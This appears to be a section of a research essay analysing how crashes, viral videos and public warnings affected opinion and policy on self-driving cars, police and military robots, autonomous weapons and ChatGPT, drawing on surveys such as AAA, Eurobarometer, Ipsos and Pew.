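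The next day, the local police chief, Sylvia Moir, said that Uber was probably not at fault. Jenkins (2018), in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*, reported that she based this on the car's video, which the public had not yet seen. Moir thought the collision would have been difficult to avoid.

On 21 March, police released a 22-second clip that showed the road ahead and the operator's face and ended just before the impact. According to CBS News, the headlights lit Herzberg only a second or two before the car reached her, which seemed to support Moir. But the operator was looking down until the last moments. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, pointed out that the car's laser and radar sensors should have detected Herzberg even in the dark (BTPM, 2018). The police now stressed that they had not determined fault. Streetsblog's *Video of the Fatal Uber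 Self-Driving Car Crash Upends the Victim-Blaming Narrative* (2018) argued that the footage had discredited the first police accounts.

The clip could not show what the software had detected. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) adds that the designers had not built its braking to avoid an imminent collision.

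The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", according to METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019), and found that Herzberg's impairment and her choice of where to cross had contributed. Viewers of the clip could therefore judge the operator fairly well, but they could easily overestimate the importance of the darkness and could not see Uber's part in the crash.

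### Fear of riding

Since 2016, the American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

| Survey | Afraid to ride (%) |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75 |
| Early 2017 | 78 |
| December 2017 | 63 |
| April 2018 | 73 |
| Early 2019 | 71 |
| Early 2020 | about 60 |
| *New method from 2021* | |
| 2021 | 54 |
| 2022 | 55 |
| January 2023 | 68 |
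| Early 2024 | 66 |
| January 2025 | 61 |

*Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that the share who were afraid rose by ten points between the last survey before the Tempe crash and the first one after it. With about 1,000 respondents in each survey, the margin of error on that difference would be about four points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the rise may not be due to the Tempe crash alone, because five days later a Tesla driver using the company's driver-assistance system died in a crash in California.

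The ten-point rise in fear after Herzberg's death was also smaller than the 15-point fall during 2017, so fewer drivers were afraid than a year earlier. No event of comparable prominence explains the fall. Since fear can change this much without a crash, it is hard to say how much of the rise the crash caused.

Most of the increase remained ten months later, in early 2019, when *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* put the share of people who were afraid at 71%. A year after that, AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reported that 12% of 1,301 drivers would trust a self-driving car and 28% did not know how they felt. That leaves about 60% afraid, slightly below the level before the crash. Fear therefore took between ten months and two years to return to its old level, far longer than the few weeks that *The Day After* held people's attention. But only 12% would trust the cars, so many of the people who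 were no longer afraid had probably become unsure.

AAA's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* warns against comparing results from before and after 2021, because the survey method changed. In the newer series, fear rose by 13 percentage points between 2022 and 2023, according to Teslarati (2024). AAA's research director, Greg Brannon, had not expected the rise and pointed to the number of high-profile crashes. No single crash stands out as the one in Tempe did. In October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi, or robotaxi, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Yet fear was two points lower in the next survey, too small a change to mean much. It then fell to 61% in 2025, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). That survey had only 888 respondents, according to Kelley Blue Book, so this drop could also be chance.

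A separate annual survey found a slower decline in confidence. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) surveyed about 2,000 people a year and analysed the answers of licensed drivers with at least some understanding of the technology. Over the six years, these drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars. A general fear of automation would not explain the results, because they also became more comfortable with fully automated trains and increasingly trusted systems that steer and brake while the driver stays in control.

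The foundation suggests that coverage of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes may have shaped these views, but it did not measure who had seen such coverage. Its survey included 316 drivers who took part both in 2019 or 2020 and in 2024 or 2025. Of those who had originally preferred a car that could drive itself anywhere, 57% later chose a lower level of automation, while nearly half of those who had wanted no automation later chose a higher level. People who start at either end of a scale can move only towards the middle, so these changes are weak evidence that enthusiasts lost confidence in the technology.

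### Two fatal crashes compared

Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* reports answers to a different question, asked before and after the Tempe crash. In January 2018, 33% of 2,201 adults thought driverless cars were safer than human drivers and 36% thought they were less safe. After the crash, the gap had grown from 3 to 23 points. As with the Harris polls on nuclear power, the gap exaggerates the change in opinion. As few as 10% of the public switching from "safer" to "less safe" could have widened it that much, a shift similar in size to the rise in AAA's figures.

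An earlier death had much less effect. In May 2016 a Tesla driver died while using the company's driver-assistance system, and the news came out on 30 June. The consulting firm AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans in mid-July, about six weeks after a previous survey. Between the two surveys, interest in self-driving cars fell by about three points, while awareness rose by about ten, to over 80%, according to Fortune (2016).

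The police video may explain why opinion moved more in 2018, since no footage of the 2016 collision circulated. But the Tesla driver had chosen to use the technology, while Herzberg was a bystander, and the pollsters asked about different things. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some people the Tempe video and giving others only a written account.

### What riding in one changes

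Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reported a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Among people who had done so, 40% would be very or extremely comfortable riding in a driverless car, compared with 5% of everyone else. In a survey of 8,567 adults that began the same month, riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to feel comfortable riding alone. TBD National Center's *America meets the self-driving car* calls experience the strongest predictor of comfort.

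Self-selection may explain much of this difference, as with the audiences of climate films. But only one adult in twenty has ridden in a driverless car, far fewer than footage can reach, so even if riding caused the entire 35-point gap in the Pew survey, it would have raised comfort in the whole population by less than two points.

Unlike riders, residents cannot choose whether a robotaxi drives down their street, and they see its mistakes as well as its ordinary journeys. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that described disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. In an earlier study by the market research firm J.D. Power, only 27% of people who had never taken a robotaxi were comfortable sharing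 the road with one, according to CBT News.

None of these surveys followed riders or residents through a crash, so they cannot show whether experience makes people react less to the next video. Testing this would require a panel that recorded who had already ridden when the crash happened. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) offers only a hint. It found that during 2026, Americans' impression of Waymo worsened while their willingness to consider using it grew. Perhaps convenience matters more to customers than bad publicity. The two changes may also have occurred among different people, as the service reached new cities.

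A rider's experience is also weak evidence of safety. American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles, so a rider can learn from a hundred uneventful trips whether the car brakes smoothly, but almost nothing about how often it kills. Crash rates over many millions of miles are more informative. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The news seldom covers crashes that robotaxis avoid, but often covers crashes they are involved in without causing. Metzger's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026), for example, describes an August 2026 crash in which a human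 driver ran into the back of a Waymo and police cited the human for following too closely.

### Suspending a company and changing the rules

People can fear riding in a driverless car without wanting to restrict it, and regular passengers can want strict inspections. FOX 26 Houston's *Poll: Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards* (2026) reported that Texans supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability for companies. Wilson's *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (2026) reported that people in Toronto accepted Waymo tests only with a human driver behind the wheel. Neither result shows how a crash affects support for regulation, and the surveys around the Tempe crash can't show it either because they asked about fear and safety.

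Eight days after the Tempe crash, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's permission to test in the state and called the video "disturbing and alarming". But he had encouraged companies to test there, and he took no action against the others. Waymo opened a commercial service in the Phoenix suburbs that December.

California also acted against a single company, Cruise, after a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that employees had tried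 to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had failed to mention the dragging.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The public had not seen the dragging, so a viral clip cannot explain the decision. The dragging, which Cruise had failed to disclose, damaged the company more than anything the public had watched. Cruise halted operations nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, ended funding for its robotaxis in December 2024.

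Waymo kept its permits, and in March 2024 another California regulator allowed it to expand into Los Angeles. Its trips grew from fewer than 1 million in 2023 to 4 million in 2024, according to Contrary Research. Later incidents brought narrower responses. After Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, federal regulators opened an investigation in October 2025, and in December the company recalled its software to correct the fault, but the cars stayed on the road. Regulators had less reason to suspend a company that disclosed a fault they could ask it to fix, and Waymo's much larger service may also have made it harder to suspend.

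General rules changed more slowly. In 2019 the NTSB called for a federal review of automated vehicles before companies test them on public roads, but it can only make recommendations. In 2021, three years after the Tempe crash and after several more Tesla crashes, the federal road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated systems. A bill to allow many more driverless cars and limit the states' power over them failed in the Senate at the end of 2018. Herzberg's death gave the bill's opponents an argument, but some senators had objected to the bill before the crash.

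California passed a more general law in September 2024. Starting in July 2026, it lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket. The collision had put robotaxis in the news, but San Francisco officials had been complaining for much longer about cars that blocked streets and fire engines.

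## Military and police robots

Since 2012 the Eurobarometer has asked people what they think of robots in general. The first three of these surveys show how opinion was changing before the best-known viral film about armed robots came out in November 2017.

### Europeans cool on robots

| % of respondents | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a positive view | 70 | 64 | 61 | 62 |
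| Say robots steal people's jobs | 70 | 70 | 72 | 66 |
| Say robots need careful management | 91 | 89 | 88 | 84 |

The 2012 figure for positive views comes from the European Commission (2012), and Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015) is the source for the other results from the first two surveys. From 2017, interviewers asked about robots and AI together. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of attitudes to AI, cites the 61% figure for 2017. The 62% figure in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) refers only to robots and AI in the workplace, so it doesn't show that the decline stopped.

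Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?* (2019), analysed the answers of 80,396 people in 27 countries from the first three surveys. They combined three questions into a score from 0 to 9. The average fell from 6.20 in 2012 to 6.01 in 2014 and 5.79 in 2017, though Europeans on the whole still liked robots. The total fall of 0.41 points equals 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). This effect is small, but it is about the average that researchers achieve when they deliberately try to change attitudes.

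It is hard to find a single event that explains this decline. The score fell about as much from 2012 to 2014 as from 2014 to 2017, whereas a single shock would probably have caused most of the fall in one period. Between 2012 and 2014, positive views became less common in every EU country except Malta, so a national scandal is an unlikely cause. They also became less common both among people who had used a robot (from 88% to 82%) and among those who had not (from 68% to 60%).

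By contrast, comfort with having a robot assist at work barely moved between 2012 and 2014, from 5.09 to 5.00 on a similar scale, and then dropped to 4.17 in 2017. Gnambs and Appel suggest that news features and documentaries about robots replacing workers may have caused the drop, though they acknowledge that they cannot show this with their data. The share who said that robots steal jobs rose by only two points over the same period, which counts somewhat against their suggestion. Perhaps the coverage made people think more about something they already believed. A general fear of robots would not explain the results, because people became slightly more comfortable with robot surgeons and driverless cars.

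The large majorities for "careful management" are less informative than they look. Interviewers read out a statement and asked whether people agreed, which can lead people to say yes regardless of their views. Someone can also want careful management without wanting a law. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, used the same statement, and 82% agreed. The researchers randomly varied whether the statement mentioned AI, robots or both, but the wording made no real difference.

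Later surveys show different trends. In *Preliminary Survey Results*, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues reported agreement of 91% in the United States and 92% across ten European countries in early 2023. The share of Americans who "totally" agreed rose from 52% in 2018 to 71% in 2023. But the Eurobarometer found that overall agreement had fallen to 84% in 2024. The Eurobarometer has usually interviewed people face to face and covers all EU countries, while the 2023 European survey was a separate online one that included Britain. The American rise is more convincing than the European one because both American surveys were online and covered the same country.

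### Slaughterbots

*Slaughterbots* is a short fictional film about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. A company executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and student activists. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the film with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that later paid online creators to warn about AI.

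*Slaughterbots* was released on 13 November 2017 and shown in Geneva during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) reports that Russell warns at the end of the video that the technology already exists and that the window to act is closing fast. The video gave viewers a specific proposal, a ban, which *The Day After* had not offered. Digital Trends reported that the Indian ambassador Amandeep Gill, who chaired the talks, replied that robots were not taking over the world and that humans were "still in charge".

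The film soon passed two million views on YouTube, and its makers later counted tens of millions across all platforms. The polling firm Ipsos had asked about autonomous weapons ten months before the release, and it repeated the question in two later surveys.

| Survey | Countries | Oppose (%) | Support (%) | Unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56 | 24 | 19 |
| November–December 2018 | 26 | 61 | 22 | 17 |
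| November 2020–January 2021 | 28 | 61 | 21 | 17 |

The first two rows come from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019) and the third from Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Human Rights Watch commissioned the two later surveys for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition it coordinated.

Opposition rose by five points after the film and was still at the higher level three years after its release. Researchers found no such lasting shift after *The Day After*, but differences between the surveys may explain part of this apparent one. The 2018 average gives equal weight to 26 countries, three more than the earlier survey covered. If the three added countries were the most opposed (Turkey, South Korea and Hungary), the other 23 would still have averaged about 59%. Adding countries can therefore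 explain at most two of the five points, provided that all 23 original countries were surveyed again. For the 2021 survey, Ipsos raised the upper age limit to 74, from 64 in most countries. Older people oppose the weapons more, so opposition may have fallen slightly among the ages surveyed before, even though the average stayed at 61%.

The changes in individual countries do not look like the effect of one film. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, which reported the 2017 survey, put support at 60% in India, 47% in China and 34% in the United States, the three most supportive countries. By late 2018 support had fallen to 50%, 32% and 24%. But in Russia, which had been the most opposed, opposition fell from 69% to 59%. Countries at either end of a ranking tend to move towards the middle when pollsters ask again, because their earlier results were partly due to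 chance. The ten-point American fall, though, is larger than chance would usually produce with 1,000 respondents. India's support had recovered to 56% in the last survey.

The film also had too few early viewers to account for the change directly. Even if the first two million views had all come from different Americans, and all of them had turned against the weapons, opposition in the United States would have risen by less than a percentage point. News coverage of the film reached more people, but military AI was also in the news for other reasons. In August 2017 the heads of more than 100 robotics and AI companies signed an open letter about autonomous weapons, and in spring 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage.

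Many people opposed these weapons before the film existed. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55% of Americans were against them. Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* (2015) reported that most respondents to an international survey by University of British Columbia researchers were also against them. People had no such objection to military robots in general. According to Robohub, 64% of British respondents to the 2012 Eurobarometer named military and security work as a priority for robots.

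The reasons people gave to Ipsos also suggest that they objected on principle rather than in reaction to the film. Of those opposed in 2018, 66% said machines should not be allowed to kill, and the figure was the same in the last survey. In 2018, 45% feared technical failures, whereas the drones in *Slaughterbots* are frightening because they work perfectly.

The film does not seem to have convinced Americans that the danger was close. In GovAI's 2018 survey, respondents estimated how likely each of 13 problems with AI was to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years. They rated autonomous weapons the least likely, at 55%, according to GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*. The same respondents trusted the American military to develop AI as much as they trusted university researchers, and more than any technology company.

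### Do context and science fiction change the answer?

Campaigners had a legal reason to care about these polls. The Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war dating from 1899, invokes the "public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Campaigners argued that autonomous weapons may already be unlawful if most people find them abhorrent.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz doubted that the polls had measured settled opinions. In two experiments described in a 2016 paper, he gave Americans different information before asking their views on autonomous weapons. People were more willing to develop the weapons if they heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops. Horowitz wrote in Duck of Minerva (2016), a blog on international politics, that support rises when the weapons are "presented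 as more necessary".

Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that Horowitz's scenarios all favoured the weapons. None of them described a machine that attacked its own side or slaughtered civilians, and she thought he would have objected if she had used one that did. In her view, the best measure of opinion is a neutral question without any scenario.

Horowitz showed that public opposition to these weapons is conditional, which is all his argument required, though Carpenter is right that the experiments cannot show where opinion would settle after a debate with arguments on both sides. A government that wants the weapons will tell voters that its rivals are building them. Public conscience is therefore a weak basis for a legal ban under the Martens Clause, because opposition weakens when a rival arms itself.

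Supporters of the weapons similarly complain that the campaign's phrase "killer robots", along with pictures from the *Terminator* films, frightens people who would otherwise judge the weapons calmly. Carpenter had found in her earlier survey that the phrase made no difference. She and Kevin Young then tested the complaint more fully in a 2018 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, which they summarised for Good Authority, a political science site.

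Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Some read about "killer robots" and others about "autonomous weapons". Half gave their opinion of the weapons after answering questions about which science-fiction films and series they had seen, and half gave it before, to test whether a reminder of the films increases opposition. Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

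People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, and those fans who got the reminder were even more so. The reminder was randomly assigned, so it probably caused that increase. The fans' greater opposition without the reminder may only reflect self-selection, since people who already distrust machines may enjoy stories about machines going wrong.

With about 500 people in each half, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of five points, the size of the rise in the Ipsos polls. It also tested a reminder of films people had seen long before, whereas *Slaughterbots* was new, realistic and explicitly political. A closer test would randomly assign people to watch *Slaughterbots* or an unrelated film and question them again months later.

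### Nine years of talks

Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported in November that almost three-quarters of people in ten European countries wanted their governments to work for a treaty banning the weapons. The same month, the convention's members adopted 11 non-binding principles.

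The Future of Life Institute timed a second film for the convention's next review conference, in December 2021. CHAI's *Future of Life Institute* (2021), a notice from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, describes it as a fictional video stressing the threat from these weapons. The conference renewed the discussions but did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The resolution asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views but did not ban the weapons. A second resolution a year later added consultations in New York. In Geneva, governments had given their group of experts until the November 2026 review conference to work out the elements of a possible agreement. Guterres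 had called for a binding treaty by 2026. In late 2026, nine years after *Slaughterbots*, no treaty banning autonomous weapons was in force.

Public opinion was a poor guide to how governments behaved. Turkey had the highest opposition of any country in the 2018 Ipsos survey, at 78%, yet its government abstained on the 2023 resolution. Russia voted against it, although 59% of Russians opposed the weapons, close to the international average. India also voted against it, but its government and public agreed. The Turkish, Russian and Indian samples leaned towards richer people with internet access, so the national figures are uncertain. Even accurate figures might not have mattered much, since few voters choose a government by its position on arms talks in Geneva. The campaign had a film, a proposal and majority support, but it still needed the consent of the countries most interested in building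 the weapons.

### New York's robot dog

A city government can act much faster than a disarmament conference. In 2020 the New York Police Department leased a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics and called it Digidog. It carried cameras and lights but no weapons, and an officer steered it remotely.

In February 2021 a video of the robot at the scene of a home invasion in the Bronx spread widely online. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez criticised the police for testing surveillance machines on poor and non-white neighbourhoods. In April a second video showed the robot with officers at a public housing building in Manhattan, and the anger grew. Both videos appeared less than a year after the murder of George Floyd, while many New Yorkers were demanding that the city spend less on police and more on schools and housing.

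City council members subpoenaed the department's records of the lease. The department disclosed in its reply that it had ended the contract on 22 April. A spokesman for Mayor Bill de Blasio called the robot creepy and welcomed the decision. John Miller, a deputy police commissioner, blamed critics for turning the machine into a target in arguments about race and surveillance.

The police lost little from the decision, since the lease was worth about $94,000 and would have expired in August anyway. The council did not pass a ban, so a later mayor could still lease or buy another robot.

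Eric Adams, a former police captain, became mayor in January 2022 after a campaign focused on crime. In April 2023 he announced that the police department would buy two of the robot dogs for $750,000, using money that police had seized from suspects. He said his predecessors had given in to a few loud people. Civil liberties groups objected again, but two years after the videos, the city had twice as many robot dogs as before and owned them outright.

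The change of mayor is enough to explain the change of policy. There is no poll from before and after the videos to show whether New Yorkers changed their minds, and they may never have had a settled view.

### San Francisco's lethal robots

A 2021 California law requires police departments to get public approval from elected officials for their military equipment. San Francisco's police therefore had to submit a written policy to the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. The policy covered 17 remote-controlled robots, which officers used mainly to inspect bombs and dangerous sites.

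Supervisor Aaron Peskin added a sentence to the draft forbidding the police to use robots as force against anyone. The police replaced it with one that allowed robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was better. They said they had no plans to fit robots with guns but might arm one with explosives, as police in Dallas had done in 2016 to kill a man who had shot dead five officers. On 29 November 2022 the supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three, after amending it so that only senior officers could authorise such a killing.

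News of "killer robots" in San Francisco spread worldwide within a day or two. Dozens of civil rights and community groups signed a letter of protest, and on 5 December the three dissenting supervisors joined demonstrators outside City Hall. One sign alluded to films in which such robots lead to disaster. Several supervisors reconsidered, including Gordon Mar, who said publicly that he regretted his vote.

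The supervisors could easily change course because local laws in San Francisco need two votes, though the second is usually a formality. On 6 December the board used the second vote to pass a version of the policy that banned lethal force by robots, and sent the question back to a committee. A year later the board had not reversed the ban.

Under the plan the protesters opposed, a police officer would have made every decision to kill, unlike with the autonomous weapons in *Slaughterbots*. Polls on autonomous weapons are therefore weak evidence of what San Franciscans thought of the plan. After the reversal, the city's voters still supported some police technology. In March 2024 they approved Proposition E, which made it easier for the police to use drones and surveillance cameras.

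The outcomes in the two cities differed partly because the decision was harder to reverse in San Francisco. The ban there was part of a written policy, and state law required the supervisors to approve any change. Police who wanted to arm a robot would have needed to ask for that power in public and win the votes of at least six of the 11 supervisors. In New York the police had cancelled a lease, and a new mayor who liked the robots could buy them without a council vote.

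## ChatGPT and the extinction warnings of 2023

Few people had ridden in a driverless car or encountered a military robot when pollsters asked about them, but anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot, which answers questions and writes text on request, on 30 November 2022. Within six months, prominent researchers had warned the public three times about where such systems might lead. Many people therefore discovered ChatGPT and heard the warnings at almost the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

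### Three warnings in ten weeks

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the group behind *Slaughterbots*, published an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The signatories, who included Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, wanted governments to impose the pause if the companies would not agree. The leading companies kept training new models.

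On 1 May 2023, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, said he wanted to speak freely about its dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

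The March letter made a specific demand, but no legislature had a bill ready that would have met it. The May statement, like *The Day After*, proposed no policy.

### Concern rose in 2023 and stayed up

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the percentage who were more concerned.

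| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and early August 2023, two months after the extinction statement. Alec Tyson of Pew told TechNewsWorld that a 14-point rise in eight months was "a notable shift in public opinion". The rise is too large to be due to chance, since the 2023 survey alone had 11,201 respondents, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*.

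The net rise in concern came mostly from people with mixed feelings. The share who were equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%.

A year later, concern was still at 51%, and it had fallen by no more than three points in any age group. This is one of the clearest lasting shifts among the technologies considered so far. By comparison, drivers' fear of self-driving cars returned to its old level within two years of the Tempe crash.

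However, Pew's question does not mention regulation or extinction. Someone can worry about AI in daily life because of cheating at school or fake pictures but have no opinion on whether companies should stop training larger models.

### A stable average with changing parts

After 2024 the national figure barely moved, but concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in June 2026, the first time a majority of that age group was concerned. Among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56% to 47%, which undid most of their rise in 2023. Both changes are large and continued over two surveys, so they are unlikely to be noise.

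Concern about AI also moved in opposite directions in the two parties. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Over the previous two years, the Republican figure had fallen by nine points, according to Pew Research Center, while the Democratic figure had risen from 46%, according to Mahoning Matters. Republicans may have been following President Donald Trump, whose administration favoured fast AI development, but Pew did not test this.

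These later changes make it doubtful that concern in 2026 is just left over from the alarm of 2023. The rise among young adults needs a more recent explanation, and worry about jobs is a plausible one. The share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among all adults rose from 64% to 71%.

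### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares a survey of 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 with a survey of a separate sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. The researchers asked both groups the same questions about seven decisions that AI might make: detecting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job candidates, ending a therapy and releasing prisoners.

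Averaged over the seven decisions, the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share who wanted humans to decide without any AI rose from 18% to 26%, so some of the demand for human control was a demand to exclude AI entirely. Most people in both surveys preferred a mix of human and AI, but their share fell from 72% to 67%. The drop was mainly among those who had been content to let AI decide while a person checked the result.

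Acceptance among university graduates stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans. A warning that frightened everyone equally would not produce this pattern, although people also differ in which news they see and whether they believe it.

Baumann and colleagues think media coverage probably played a major part. The share of Swiss news that mentioned AI tripled, and reports of chatbots inventing facts or showing bias could have made people trust other AI systems less. But the researchers did not record what anyone had read or watched. The surveys were seventeen months apart, and Switzerland had no comparable group that had missed the AI boom. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it.

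The extinction warnings are probably not the main cause of the Swiss results. Before answering, respondents read a definition of AI with instructions to think of systems already in use and their obvious successors, and to disregard superhuman machines from films, though some may have ignored this. The questions were about loans and diagnoses, and ChatGPT made neither kind of decision, so people seem to have applied what they had learned or heard about one kind of AI to others.

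### Dutch readers and their newspapers

A Dutch study came closer to testing the effect of the news itself. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) surveyed a panel about ChatGPT four times between January and October 2023, starting with 1,212 people and ending with 750. They also collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from Dutch newspapers and news sites, and used a language model to classify each sentence about ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers then estimated each person's exposure by combining how often they used each outlet with what that outlet had published in the four weeks before the survey.

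Awareness of ChatGPT rose from 56% in the first of these surveys to 88% in the last, and the news apparently helped. Among people who had not yet heard of ChatGPT, the model predicted that 54% of those with high exposure would learn about it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure.

People whose usual news outlets carried more negative sentences about ChatGPT were no more likely to decide that it would make society worse. Neutral and positive coverage made no detectable difference either. This counts against Mazur's hypothesis about the quantity of coverage, at least for ChatGPT over these months.

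The average answer dipped in the spring and then recovered. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (better), people who had heard of it gave an average of 3.58 in January and February, 3.32 in March and April, 3.54 in July and August, and 3.59 in the autumn. The low point came around the time of the pause letter and was about a fifth of a standard deviation below the earlier average. The dip had almost disappeared by midsummer, even though Hinton's departure and the extinction statement came in between.

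The pause letter may have caused the dip, or the mix of respondents may have changed. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT were asked the question, and that group grew from 56% to 73% of the sample between the first two surveys. The newcomers may have been more sceptical. Dubèl and colleagues concluded that views became slightly more positive over the year. Their statistical model controls for each person's previous answer, so its trend starts from the spring survey, when views were lowest, and part of the improvement may be a recovery from the dip.

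The study is a limited test of the warnings. It gathered articles by searching for "ChatGPT", so it would have missed any report on the extinction statement that didn't name the chatbot. It estimated exposure from people's usual reading habits, not from the articles they opened. Coverage also did not become more negative during the year, so the researchers had no wave of alarming news to study.

News coverage may affect opinion more when people know less about AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used a 2020 panel survey of Americans and found that following technology news did predict how support for AI changed. At that time people could not question a chatbot and judge its answers for themselves. Stories about progress also made up 55% of coverage, compared with 33% for stories about technology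 running out of control, so regular readers received a clearer message than Dutch readers did in 2023.

### Local officials moved towards regulation

Neither European study measured support for regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) did, but among elected officials of American counties, towns and cities instead of the public. It surveyed 524 officials in May and June 2022 and a different sample of 504 in the same months of 2023.

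The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. The margin of error on the difference is about six points, so the increase is far larger than chance would produce. Republican support rose from 43% to 68% and Democratic support from 75% to 84%. Republicans also made up a slightly larger share of the second sample, which alone would have lowered overall support.

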